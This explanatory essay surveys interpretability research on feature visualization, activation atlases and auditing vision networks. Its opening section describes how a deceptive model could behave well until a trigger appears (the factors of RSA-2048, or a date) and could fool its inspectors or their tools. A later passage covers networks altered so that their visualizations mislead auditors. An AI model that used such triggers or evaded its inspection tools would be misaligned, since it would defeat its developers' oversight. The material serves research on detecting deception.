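Testing does give some protection against failures that are merely rare. Suppose a model fails with the same unknown probability at every step, and that before training every value of this probability seems equally likely. If the model then gets through m training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next n steps is

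n / (m + n + 1)

After a million steps without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 0.1 percent in the next thousand steps and about 50 percent in the next million. Hubinger stressed that these estimates hold only if the situations in use are just like those in training. A deceptive model would look for differences between the two.

Christiano's example of such a difference is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody had published. A model could behave well until it sees the factors in its input, which it can check with a single multiplication. No adversary could produce that input during training, because that would mean factoring the number. But somebody will probably publish the factors one day, and the model may then come across them. A simpler trigger would be the date, since training data always come from the past.

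Anyone who watches only this model's outputs would miss the problem, just as they would miss the encrypted messages in MIRI's cat pictures. An inspector might find the check for the two primes, or the goal behind it, by looking inside the model. But the inspector then depends on the tools, and the model may be able to influence what they show. In Hubinger's account of auditing, developers get their second try only if the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

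Hubinger proposed that the overseer doubt every model by default and approve one only if it is so transparent that any unacceptable behavior would have been visible. This prevents a deceptive model from passing just by being hard to read, but it also rejects harmless models that are hard to read. Somebody therefore has to be able to build a model that is both competitive and readable, which Hubinger considered the most critical condition. Hubinger saw three ways to do this: inspecting finished models, rewarding transparency during training, and choosing a more transparent architecture from the start. Hubinger returned to this division in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) but mostly set architecture aside.

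### Training on what the tools show

Rewarding transparency during training is dangerous because a model trained to look right in its developers' interface may end up fooling them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) pointed this out in the same passage that proposed feedback on process. Others had discussed similar ideas under the name "cognitive steganography".

If the score that training improves depends partly on what an interface displays, training can raise the score by changing how the network makes its decisions or by changing only the display. For example, if developers penalize a hiring model for using the one neuron that responds to an applicant's sex, training might remove that information from the network, or it might spread it over a hundred neurons that the developers aren't watching. This can happen even if the model has no goal of deceiving anyone.

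Christiano saw a similar risk in repairs. If developers repeatedly look inside a model, find a fault and train it away, they may end up removing the faults they can understand and leaving the rest. Christiano thought that developers with any doubts about their tools should treat a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rethink the project.

Feedback on process can make auditing harder. Once developers have trained a network to get clean results from a tool, those results are weaker evidence that the network is safe. They would need to audit it with a different tool that they had kept out of training.

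### Would stronger networks be easier to read?

All four uses require tools that keep working as networks improve. According to Hubinger, Olah believed, unlike many safety researchers, that very strong interpretability was possible. Olah imagined turning a network back into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Producing it might require inspecting every neuron.

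Olah also used a graph to forecast how interpretability would change as models got stronger. The curve starts high because the coefficients of a simple linear regression are easy to understand. It then drops, and Olah's theory was that networks of middling strength lack the capacity to express full concepts, so they use confused ones. As networks get stronger, their concepts become crisper, so the curve rises again until about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, so the curve falls again. The main evidence was that InceptionV1 seemed more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. In the January 2020 Alignment Newsletter, Shah reported independently reaching much the same view, and guessed that AI ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts that people can understand.

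Filan found the evidence for this weak. A network might use concepts that people find easy to understand and still store them in a form that is hard to recover. Neuroscientists have this problem with the human brain, whose concepts are by definition human. Olah accepted that methods for vision models might fail on very large networks, language models or systems that plan. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand vision models too.

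Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested part of the forecast. They compared nine image networks, from InceptionV1 to one with about 13 times as many parameters. Two of the nine had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. For each of 767 units, mostly channels, paid online workers saw nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least, then picked which of two new images activates it more. When the examples were real photographs, the workers were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the results differed little between networks. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were harder to interpret.

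The 80 percent came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, the scores dropped sharply. People who can recognize what activates a unit most may still not know how it responds to other images.

These results count against the idea that neurons become easier to interpret as networks grow. They are less conclusive about concepts, because the experiment assumed that each feature has its own neuron. If networks spread features over many neurons, the concepts could become crisper while individual neurons stayed hard to interpret. The experiment also left out AlexNet, so it did not test the comparison Olah had relied on.

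In recent work on language models, design has mattered more than size for interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an automated test of how interpretable a model's neurons are, in which guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary model scored 0.605, and a much wider one only 0.667. An equally wide model that keeps only its strongest activations scored 0.866.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found a pattern closer to Olah's rising curve. Their company, Guide Labs, trains language models to route their predictions through labeled concepts from a library of more than 33,000. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, models that used more computing power predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on information outside them. The loss in performance was small and did not grow. However, Madsen and colleagues tested their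 own models, using measures built around their own concepts. The concepts also sit just before the model's output, so they can show what contributed to a word but not how the earlier layers computed the concepts.

For ordinary language models the forecast still looks doubtful. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) calls it challenging to apply detailed interpretability methods to models with more than 70 billion parameters. One possible reason is that larger models have more superposition, storing more features than a layer has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Olah's theory suggests the opposite, since a network with more capacity should have room for cleaner concepts. So far the best evidence that networks become more readable as they grow comes from networks designed to be readable, which fits Olah's hopes for deliberate design better than the forecast.

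### Five tests

These researchers' writing contains five requirements that later work can be held to, though none of the researchers drew up a checklist or said what score would be good enough. An auditor who may be facing a deceptive model needs all five, but some uses need less. For example, a designer can benefit from understanding one part of a network.

1. Researchers have to find the right units. The interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* depend on each neuron having a fairly consistent meaning across images, but Olah and colleagues also found "poly-semantic" neurons, which respond to a mixture of things such as cats and cars. An explanation built from such neurons is ambiguous, so researchers need parts of the network that each mean one thing.

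2. Explanations have to be faithful. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team offered a working definition: an interpretable version of the network should be able to replace the original with no effect on its final accuracy. Goh allowed for rounding the weights and removing those that make no difference, but had no interest in approximations. Even this definition has a gap, since a replacement could match the original's accuracy and still lack a rare behavior, such as a response to the factors of RSA-2048.

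3. Explanations have to cover most of the model. Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their methods showed only specific aspects of a network's behavior, and called for broader coverage. The mechanism behind a harmful behavior might take up a tiny part of a large network, so an inspector who understands 90 percent of it cannot rule one out.

4. The methods have to catch faults that nobody was looking for. Olah wanted tools that find problems reliably and don't have to "get lucky". Confirming a bias that people already suspect is useful, but it is an easier task than the auditing game, in which the auditor has no idea what the fault is.

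5. The methods have to hold when the model is under pressure to look good. The pressure can come from a model that is trying to deceive its inspectors, or from developers who train on what their tools display. Olah and colleagues recognized that such training puts the tools in an adversarial setting, and Hubinger expected relaxed adversarial training to depend heavily on tools that can withstand attempts at deception. A method that works on an ordinary network may still fail on one that has learned, or that training has shaped, to satisfy it.

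## How does feature visualization work, and what did it leave unexplained?

To audit a network, a researcher first has to find out what its parts respond to. Feature visualization does this by generating an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or channel. Another way is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate it most. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualization in 2009, and Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published the best-known version in *Feature Visualization* in November 2017.

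Feature visualization generates an image from scratch because photographs contain things that usually occur together. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives the example of a channel whose most activating photographs show a dog and a tennis ball. The channel might respond to the dog, the ball or both. A generated image should contain only what raises the activation, so if the channel responds only to the ball, the image should show a ball without a dog. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore argued that their method separates the causes of a network's behavior from things that correlate with those causes.

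### From noise to an image

In training, the images stay fixed while an automatic process adjusts the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. It starts from random noise and calculates how much the chosen activation would change if each pixel value rose slightly. These numbers together form the gradient. The procedure then moves all the pixels a small distance in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

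new image = old image + step size × gradient

If the inputs 2, 1 and 3 in the earlier example are pixel values, the gradient of the neuron's activation is its three weights, 0.5, −1 and 0.4. A step size of 0.1 changes the pixels to 2.05, 0.9 and 3.04, which raises the activation from 1.2 to 1.341. For a neuron deep in a network, the computer has to work backwards through all the layers below it to calculate the gradient. It has to repeat this calculation at every step, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

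What appears in the image depends on which number the procedure increases.

| Target | Number to increase |
|---|---|
| One neuron | the activation of one channel at one position |
| A channel | the sum of the channel's activations over all positions |
| A layer | the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations |
| A class, by score | the score for one label, before the network turns scores into probabilities |
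| A class, by probability | the probability of one label |

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their images for channels, but they also made some for classes, and these were better when they optimized the class's score instead of its probability. The usual explanation is that probabilities add up to one, so the procedure can raise the probability of "banana" by removing evidence for other classes, without adding a banana to the image. They also thought that probabilities might be harder to optimize.

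The procedure can also find an image that lowers a neuron's activation instead of raising it. *Learned Features* shows an InceptionV1 neuron that responds most strongly to wheels. The image that makes the neuron's value most negative, before the ReLU, contains something like eyes. Someone who saw only the wheel image would not expect this.

The layer objective is the basis of DeepDream, the method's best-known offshoot. The slope of a² is 2a, so the most active detectors get the strongest push. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) applied this objective to photographs instead of noise. If a cloud looked a little like a bird, each repetition made it look more like one, until a detailed bird appeared. The three engineers released the code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (2015).

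*Inceptionism* also describes an early case of researchers finding a fault this way. When the engineers generated images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached. They suggested that every dumbbell in the training images might have had an arm holding it. The method revealed a correlation that the network had learned, which an auditor would want to know about.

### Why the simple version produces noise

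On its own, the procedure usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. If the procedure runs long enough, some of what the neuron normally detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates.

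The noise comes partly from the way convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Some layers move their detectors by more than one pixel at a time. A detector three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others only once. Some pixels therefore have more influence on the result than their neighbors, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. Each optimization step adds some of this pattern to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said they did not fully understand the noise.

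*Feature Visualization* sorts the existing remedies into three families. Frequency penalties directly suppress fine detail by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at each step. They reduce the noise but also weaken real edges, which are fine detail too.

Random transformations shift, rotate or scale the image slightly before each step. After a small shift, a picture of an ear still activates the neuron, but a pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel no longer does. Even small transformations were very effective.

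Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. They give the most photorealistic images, but a viewer may not be able to tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the second model.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a remedy that changes how the computer represents the image. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so pixel values are correlated. To remove these correlations, they represented the image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, a Fourier representation, and scaled the patterns so that each would have equal energy in a typical photograph. They removed the correlations between red, green and blue in a similar way, using measurements from the training images.

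The scaling matters because fine patterns are much weaker than coarse ones in most photographs. If a pattern has typical strength s, the computer adjusts a number z and gives the pattern a strength of s × z in the image. The gradient for z is s times the gradient for the pattern's strength, and a change in z changes that strength by s times as much, so a simple gradient step changes the pattern in proportion to s². A fine pattern that is typically a tenth as strong as a coarse one therefore changes only a hundredth as much for the same gradient.

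This slows the buildup of noise but does not prevent it, and the best possible image stays the same. It was unclear whether the new description only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. The images kept improving with more steps, which suggests that the search had not finished. But the new description seemed to reduce the noise even without the other remedies.

For most of the published images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined this description with random transformations. They ran 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimization method that adapts the size of each step, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program

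- padded the image by 16 pixels
- shifted it by up to 16 pixels
- scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05
- rotated it by up to 5 degrees either way
- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels
- cropped the padding.

These choices affect what a viewer sees, so the images are not a direct readout of the network. The article describes a spectrum of constraints, from none at all to using only photographs from the dataset. With no constraints, the result is an adversarial example, which is little help in understanding how the network handles real pictures. Strong constraints make the image more realistic but can bring back misleading correlations.

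### Several images for one neuron

One image can mislead even if it is free of noise, because it may show only one of the things that activate a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore made several images at once and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. The term uses a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. For channels i and j,

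G(i, j) = Σ a(x, y, i) × a(x, y, j)

where a(x, y, i) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y), and the sum runs over all positions. Because of the sum, the matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur, so moving the same texture to another corner barely changes it. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images:

diversity = −Σ cos(G<sub>p</sub>, G<sub>q</sub>), for all pairs of different images p and q

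The cosine is 1 when two matrices have the same proportions and smaller when their proportions differ. The procedure maximizes this term together with the activation.

Channel 143 in layer mixed4a shows why the diversity term helps. A single image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, but all of them had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the channel detects this texture, and one showed a spoon whose color and texture were similar enough to dog fur to activate it.

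In this case the researchers used the images to form a hypothesis and the photographs to check it. The diversity term cannot replace this check, because it can make the images differ by adding irrelevant things, such as eyes. It can also divide a feature in unnatural ways. For a channel that responds to balls, ideally one image would show soccer balls and another golf balls, but the term does not ensure this.

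### Neuron 4e:55

Another channel, channel 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55), responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars, which have nothing in common that a person would recognize. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a neural network.

Choosing what to visualize was a bigger problem than the noise. Feature visualization can make an image for any neuron or direction, but it does not show which ones to choose. Layer mixed4e has 832 channels, so each direction in it is a list of 832 numbers, and there are infinitely many directions. Some combinations of channels make sense. When the researchers added a channel for black and white to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. They also gradually blended pairs of channels, such as one that seemed to detect artistic patterns and one that seemed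 to detect lizard eyes. But hundreds of directions interact in a real network, and these experiments cover only a few at a time.

The evidence on whether single neurons are special was mixed. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that random directions seemed just as meaningful as individual neurons. In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues compared channels with images in which people had labeled every pixel, using more than 1,000 concepts. *Learned Features* describes how they replaced one layer's channels with mixtures of those channels while preserving the network's accuracy, and found that fewer of the mixtures matched a concept. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a similar impression, that random directions often seem interpretable but less often than neurons do. They wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether any particularly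 meaningful ones existed. One later explanation for neurons like 4e:55 is superposition.

*Feature Visualization* lists three problems for further work: how neurons interact, which units are most meaningful, and how to show every side of a feature. It also says that feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. *Learned Features* warns of an "illusion of interpretability", in which people who have seen many such images believe they understand the network. InceptionV1 has more than 5,000 channels, so showing a positive image, a negative image and eight photographs for each would take more than 50,000 pictures.

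### Do the images help people predict activations?

For three years, researchers judged the images mostly by whether they looked meaningful. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use them to predict what activates a channel. Participants studied example images for a channel in InceptionV1, either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or photographs, and then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more. Zimmermann and colleagues later used the same task to compare nine networks.

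In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 72 percent of the time with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs.

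The second experiment also compared experts with lay people and found no significant difference. In the first experiment, channels that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret did only slightly, and not significantly, better than random ones. This answers the common suspicion that the published images looked meaningful only because somebody had selected them.

These results refute the idea that synthetic images are the better guide to which photographs activate a channel most. The images may still be useful, since 82 percent is well above guessing. Borowski and colleagues also used only the easy version of the task, in which the new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range.

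The experiment also doesn't test the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate causes from correlations. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, someone who wrongly thinks it responds to whole dogs will still usually pick the right photograph, because the two usually appear together.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. A person who knows that the channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

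The experiment involved 323 paid online workers and two of the researchers. The workers were right about 60 percent of the time with no example images and about 68 percent with synthetic ones. They were right 66 or 67 percent of the time with photographs, with a mix of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63 percent of the time, without any knowledge of the channel.

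This counts against the claim that synthetic images give people a special insight into causes. But the two researchers who had designed the task did only one to six percentage points better than the workers, and a test on which nobody does well may not distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one. The patches also had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always isolate the feature that mattered. A finer test might still find a difference, but this one does not support the 2017 article's claim.

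Both studies used InceptionV1, the network researchers had tuned the method for. In their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found photographs more helpful than synthetic images for every network they tried both on. In the harder version of the task, people with synthetic images did little better than guessing. Synthetic images from a network trained to resist adversarial examples were more helpful than those from its ordinary version. This fits the idea that adversarial patterns spoil the images, but photographs were still far more helpful.

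All of these experiments measured what people learn from the images. They are weaker evidence about whether the images are faithful to the network, because an image could be accurate and still be hard for people to use.

### Networks altered so that the images mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied faithfulness directly. They altered InceptionV1 so that its images no longer matched its behavior on photographs. Suppose unit F in the last layer responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They added a classifier, E, which outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic image. Three further units then work as a switch, where k is a large number:

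B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and the procedure produces an image of a donut. The classifier distinguished the two cases correctly 99.49 percent of the time, which is easy because the procedure starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph.

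When Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they added units that activate only above the levels photographs reach. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

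An outside auditor therefore cannot rely on feature visualization alone to check a model from a developer with something to hide. The result does not show that ordinary training creates such circuits, and Geirhos and colleagues accepted that the scenario might rarely be plausible. An auditor who also traced the weights might notice a classifier that takes the pixels as input and controls the last layer.

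They therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. If an image made for the class "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do on the way to the last layer. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, which means the network processed the cat image and photographs of cats about as differently as it processes photographs of cats and photographs of airplanes. The scores rose only in the last third.

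This result is more troubling than those from the altered networks, because nobody had tampered with this network. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They checked only images of classes, from the last layer, because the correct meaning of each unit there is known, so the result supports their conclusion most directly for those images. Images for a curve detector in an early layer pass through fewer layers and might do better or worse.

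Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what a unit's extreme activations reveal about its other activations. Someone who knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, can guess the midpoint for any other input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method based on this information can guarantee a smaller error, because another network can have the same two extremes and behave very differently in between. For instance, two channels might peak on the same picture of a dog's face, while only one of them also responds to every other furry object. The guarantee improves only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

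The theorem rules out a guarantee from the extremes alone, but researchers may still learn something from several varied images together with photographs that activate the unit to different degrees, which is how Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert studied the dog-fur channel. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommended using the images to explore but not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods. They added that even the combination may be unreliable, since other researchers had shown how to manipulate a network's most activating photographs too.

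### Newer versions of the method

Researchers still use the 2017 method, now often on directions instead of neurons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses it to interpret directions that stand for concepts such as cats and pool tables. *SALVE* (2025) uses similar random transformations to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active features.

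On newer networks the method often produces repetitive patterns. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that ResNet-50 correctly classified only 21 percent of the images that the Fourier method had made for its classes. The paper's alternative method adjusts an image until the activations inside the network have the same distribution as they do for real photographs. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9 percent of these images, and a separate model correctly classified 67 percent, almost matching its accuracy on real photographs. The 58 people in the user study also found these images easier to understand.

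The improvement comes partly from using photographs as a reference, which can reintroduce correlations. If birds usually appear on grass, the image for a beak detector may contain grass. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to activations that matter for the chosen neuron, so the result depends on how well they can estimate which activations matter.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express the same trade-off in a formula. Instead of looking for one image with the highest activation, they draw a range of images x with probability

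q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation of the chosen feature, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. When β is zero, the formula gives ordinary pictures that say nothing about the feature. As β grows, the images activate the feature more strongly but look less natural. Zhou and colleagues proved that, for a given average activation, this formula stays as close as possible to natural images. In practice they have to take p(x) from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, so some of what a viewer sees may still come from the generator.

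## Could people see a whole layer at once and find faults in it?

Feature visualization deals with one neuron or direction at a time, but a photograph of a dog activates many of a layer's channels at once. Olah and colleagues published two articles on how to show people a whole layer, both using InceptionV1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, from March 2018, covers what a layer does with a single photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), published exactly a year later, combines activations from a million photographs into one map.

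### Following a Labrador through the network

In a 2018 example, InceptionV1 turns a photograph of a puppy and a kitten into a cube of activations, or block of numbers, at each hidden layer. In Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan gave the example of learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which is little help even to an expert.

Olah and colleagues' remedy was a semantic dictionary, which pairs each activation with a feature visualization of the neuron that produced it and sorts the pairs by strength. Someone who looks up the puppy can see that a floppy-ear detector is active. They used pictures instead of words because a word can hide differences between similar detectors, and because some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

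A semantic dictionary shows what the network has detected, but not whether it made any difference to the label. For that, Olah and colleagues used attribution:

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient here is how fast the score for a class rises as the activation rises. Suppose three channels are active at one position in the photograph (the numbers are invented):

| Channel | Activation | Gradient for "Labrador" | Attribution to "Labrador" | Gradient for "tiger cat" | Attribution to "tiger cat" |
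|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| floppy ear | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| dog snout | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| whiskers | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.1 | | −0.7 |

This position supports "Labrador" and counts against "tiger cat", mostly because of the floppy ear. Adding up all the channels' attributions at one position shows how much that part of the photograph mattered, while adding up one channel's attributions over all positions shows how much that detector mattered.

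The formula assumes that the score changes linearly. That is accurate for the last hidden layer but only an approximation for earlier ones, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had found many attribution methods unreliable. Some layers of InceptionV1 keep only the largest activation in each small area, so the true gradient gives that activation all the credit and makes the maps noisy. For maps of positions, Olah and colleagues instead divided the credit among the activations in proportion to their size, which made the maps easier to read but meant they no longer showed the exact gradient.

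Researchers mostly used attribution to make saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a label. Olah and colleagues thought pixels were a poor unit, since a pixel means little by itself and its value changes with the picture's brightness. By applying attribution to hidden layers, they could check whether the floppy ear mattered for "Labrador". They could also apply it between two hidden layers to see which earlier detectors had contributed to the floppy-ear detector and which later ones it supported.

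### Too much information or too little

Layer mixed4d has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, so it contains 103,488 activations, too many for anyone to look at as individual pictures. They can be summarized by position, which leaves out which detector was responsible, or by channel, which leaves out where in the photograph the detector was active. Even a list of channels can take a person hours to go through, because many channels affect the result slightly. Olah and colleagues accepted that any grouping loses some information in exchange for a manageable size.

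They looked for a better trade-off in matrix factorization. They rearranged the cube into a table A with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it by multiplying two much smaller tables:

A ≈ S × C

S records how strongly each group is present at each position, and C records how much each channel belongs to each group. With six groups, the two tables for mixed4d contain 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488. The viewer sees only six pictures, each with a map of where in the photograph the group is active. Olah and colleagues did not allow negative numbers in either table, which made the approximation less efficient but, in their experience, made the groups more meaningful.

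The groups depend on what the approximation is designed to preserve. It can preserve the activations, which show what the network detected; the gradients, which show what would change its behavior; or the attributions, which show what caused the current label. A summary of the activations could omit a detector that is barely active but has a large effect on the label. An auditor would therefore need to choose the summary carefully and make new groups for every photograph.

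Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative. They thought an interface deserved trust only if it did not mislead people about the model, but they did not test this with users. They ended by saying that interpretability could become "a powerful tool in enabling meaningful human oversight". The acknowledgments thank Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems*, for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety.

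### A map of a million activations

An auditor who studies one photograph at a time may never see the one that reveals a fault. Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of everything a layer commonly represents. They argued that pictures of each neuron would not provide one, because a network rarely uses a neuron alone. They compared neurons to letters, which reveal much less about English than common words do.

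To make an activation atlas of one layer, they

1. ran a million randomly chosen training images through InceptionV1
2. picked one random position in each image, away from the edges, and recorded the activations of all the layer's channels there, typically about 500 numbers
3. used a program called UMAP to turn each of these million lists into a point on a flat map, with similar lists close together
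4. laid a grid over the map and averaged the lists within each cell
5. used feature visualization to make an image for each average
6. calculated the attribution of each list to all 1,000 classes, averaged the results within each cell, and labeled the cell with the class it supported most.

For the images, they changed what feature visualization maximizes. If v is the average for a cell and h is the list of activations that the image produces, the usual objective is the dot product h · v, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. They used

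objective = (h · v) × cos(h, v)<sup>n</sup>

The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, so the extra factor favors an image that activates the channels in the same proportions as v over one that activates a few very strongly.

Animal heads fill one corner of the atlas of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network. Fur appears below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then sand and water. Other areas show people, text, and fruit arranged mostly by color. Atlases of several layers show concepts separating and combining. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals, and by mixed4b people and animals have separate areas. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but they have merged into a single image by mixed5b, near the end of the network.

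The people shown in the mixed4c atlas had a uniform skin color. Carter and colleagues suspected that this reflected the training data. An audit for bias should detect patterns like this.

### Noodles, baseballs and locomotives

Carter and colleagues found more specific faults by comparing two similar classes. They kept the activations that contributed strongly to either class and arranged them from left to right by which class they favored. Then they looked for images that seemed out of place and tested their suspicions by pasting a matching picture into a photograph.

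| Original label | Picture added | New label | Suspected reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| snorkel | steam locomotive | scuba diver | the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks |
| grey whale | baseball | great white shark | red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and pink mouth |
| frying pan | noodles | wok | the training images show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans |

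Adding a small baseball to the whale image was enough to change the network's label to a shark, and a larger one changed it to "baseball". In Google's announcement, Carter (2019) described the confusion between the baseball's stitching and a shark's teeth as a sign that the network was taking a shortcut.

The noodles are a different kind of fault. The network has probably recognized them correctly, but they are a poor reason to call a pan a wok. The arm attached to the dumbbells in *Inceptionism* reflects the same mistake. OpenAI found the noodles especially interesting because bias can arise in the same way, when a network relies on something that correlates with the right answer but does not cause it.

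Carter and colleagues also tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 40 percent of images, or about 50 percent when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. According to OpenAI, noodles in the corner worked 45 percent of the time, and some patches that exploited shared detectors worked up to 93 percent of the time. Carter and colleagues compared the patches with random noise to check that they weren't just covering up the original object, but did not report how often a picture of an unrelated object had the same effect.

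Although computers can design patches that fool a network much more reliably, these patches are interesting because people designed them from what they had understood about the network. Rohin Shah, in the March 2019 Alignment Newsletter, thought this clearly showed that the researchers were learning something real. Shah next wanted to see researchers use such knowledge to fix a network.

Researchers later found a different weakness by studying the neurons of CLIP, a newer vision model. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that some of these neurons respond to both literal and symbolic versions of a concept, and that this abstraction makes a new kind of attack possible.

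### Was this an audit?

The atlas revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In an interview with VentureBeat, Carter described the noodles as "something we didn't know about before it was revealed through the atlas". Finding an unknown fault is stronger evidence that a tool is useful for auditing than confirming a known bias. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "our lack of understanding handicaps our ability to audit neural networks" and makes it harder to ensure they are safe in high-stakes uses. The atlas article is more modest, suggesting that understanding the hidden layers can reveal places where the model "isn't doing what we want".

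The researchers found three faults, but nobody knows what share of all such faults these are. An auditing game would show this. The 93 percent measures only how well one patch works once somebody has found it. InceptionV1's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and people chose which of them to compare. Carter and colleagues said that some comparisons reveal no such patches, and that some of the suspicious images have no effect when tested. They expected a different method to be better for finding patches systematically.

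Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search for copy/paste attacks in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program first generates artificial patches that make a network confuse one class with another. It then searches about 265,000 real pictures for those that produce similar activations near the end of the network, tests the best 300 and keeps ten. They tried it on all nine earlier ImageNet examples that they knew of, including three from the atlas article, and found successful patches for each. They used ResNet-18, so faults of this kind are not limited to InceptionV1.

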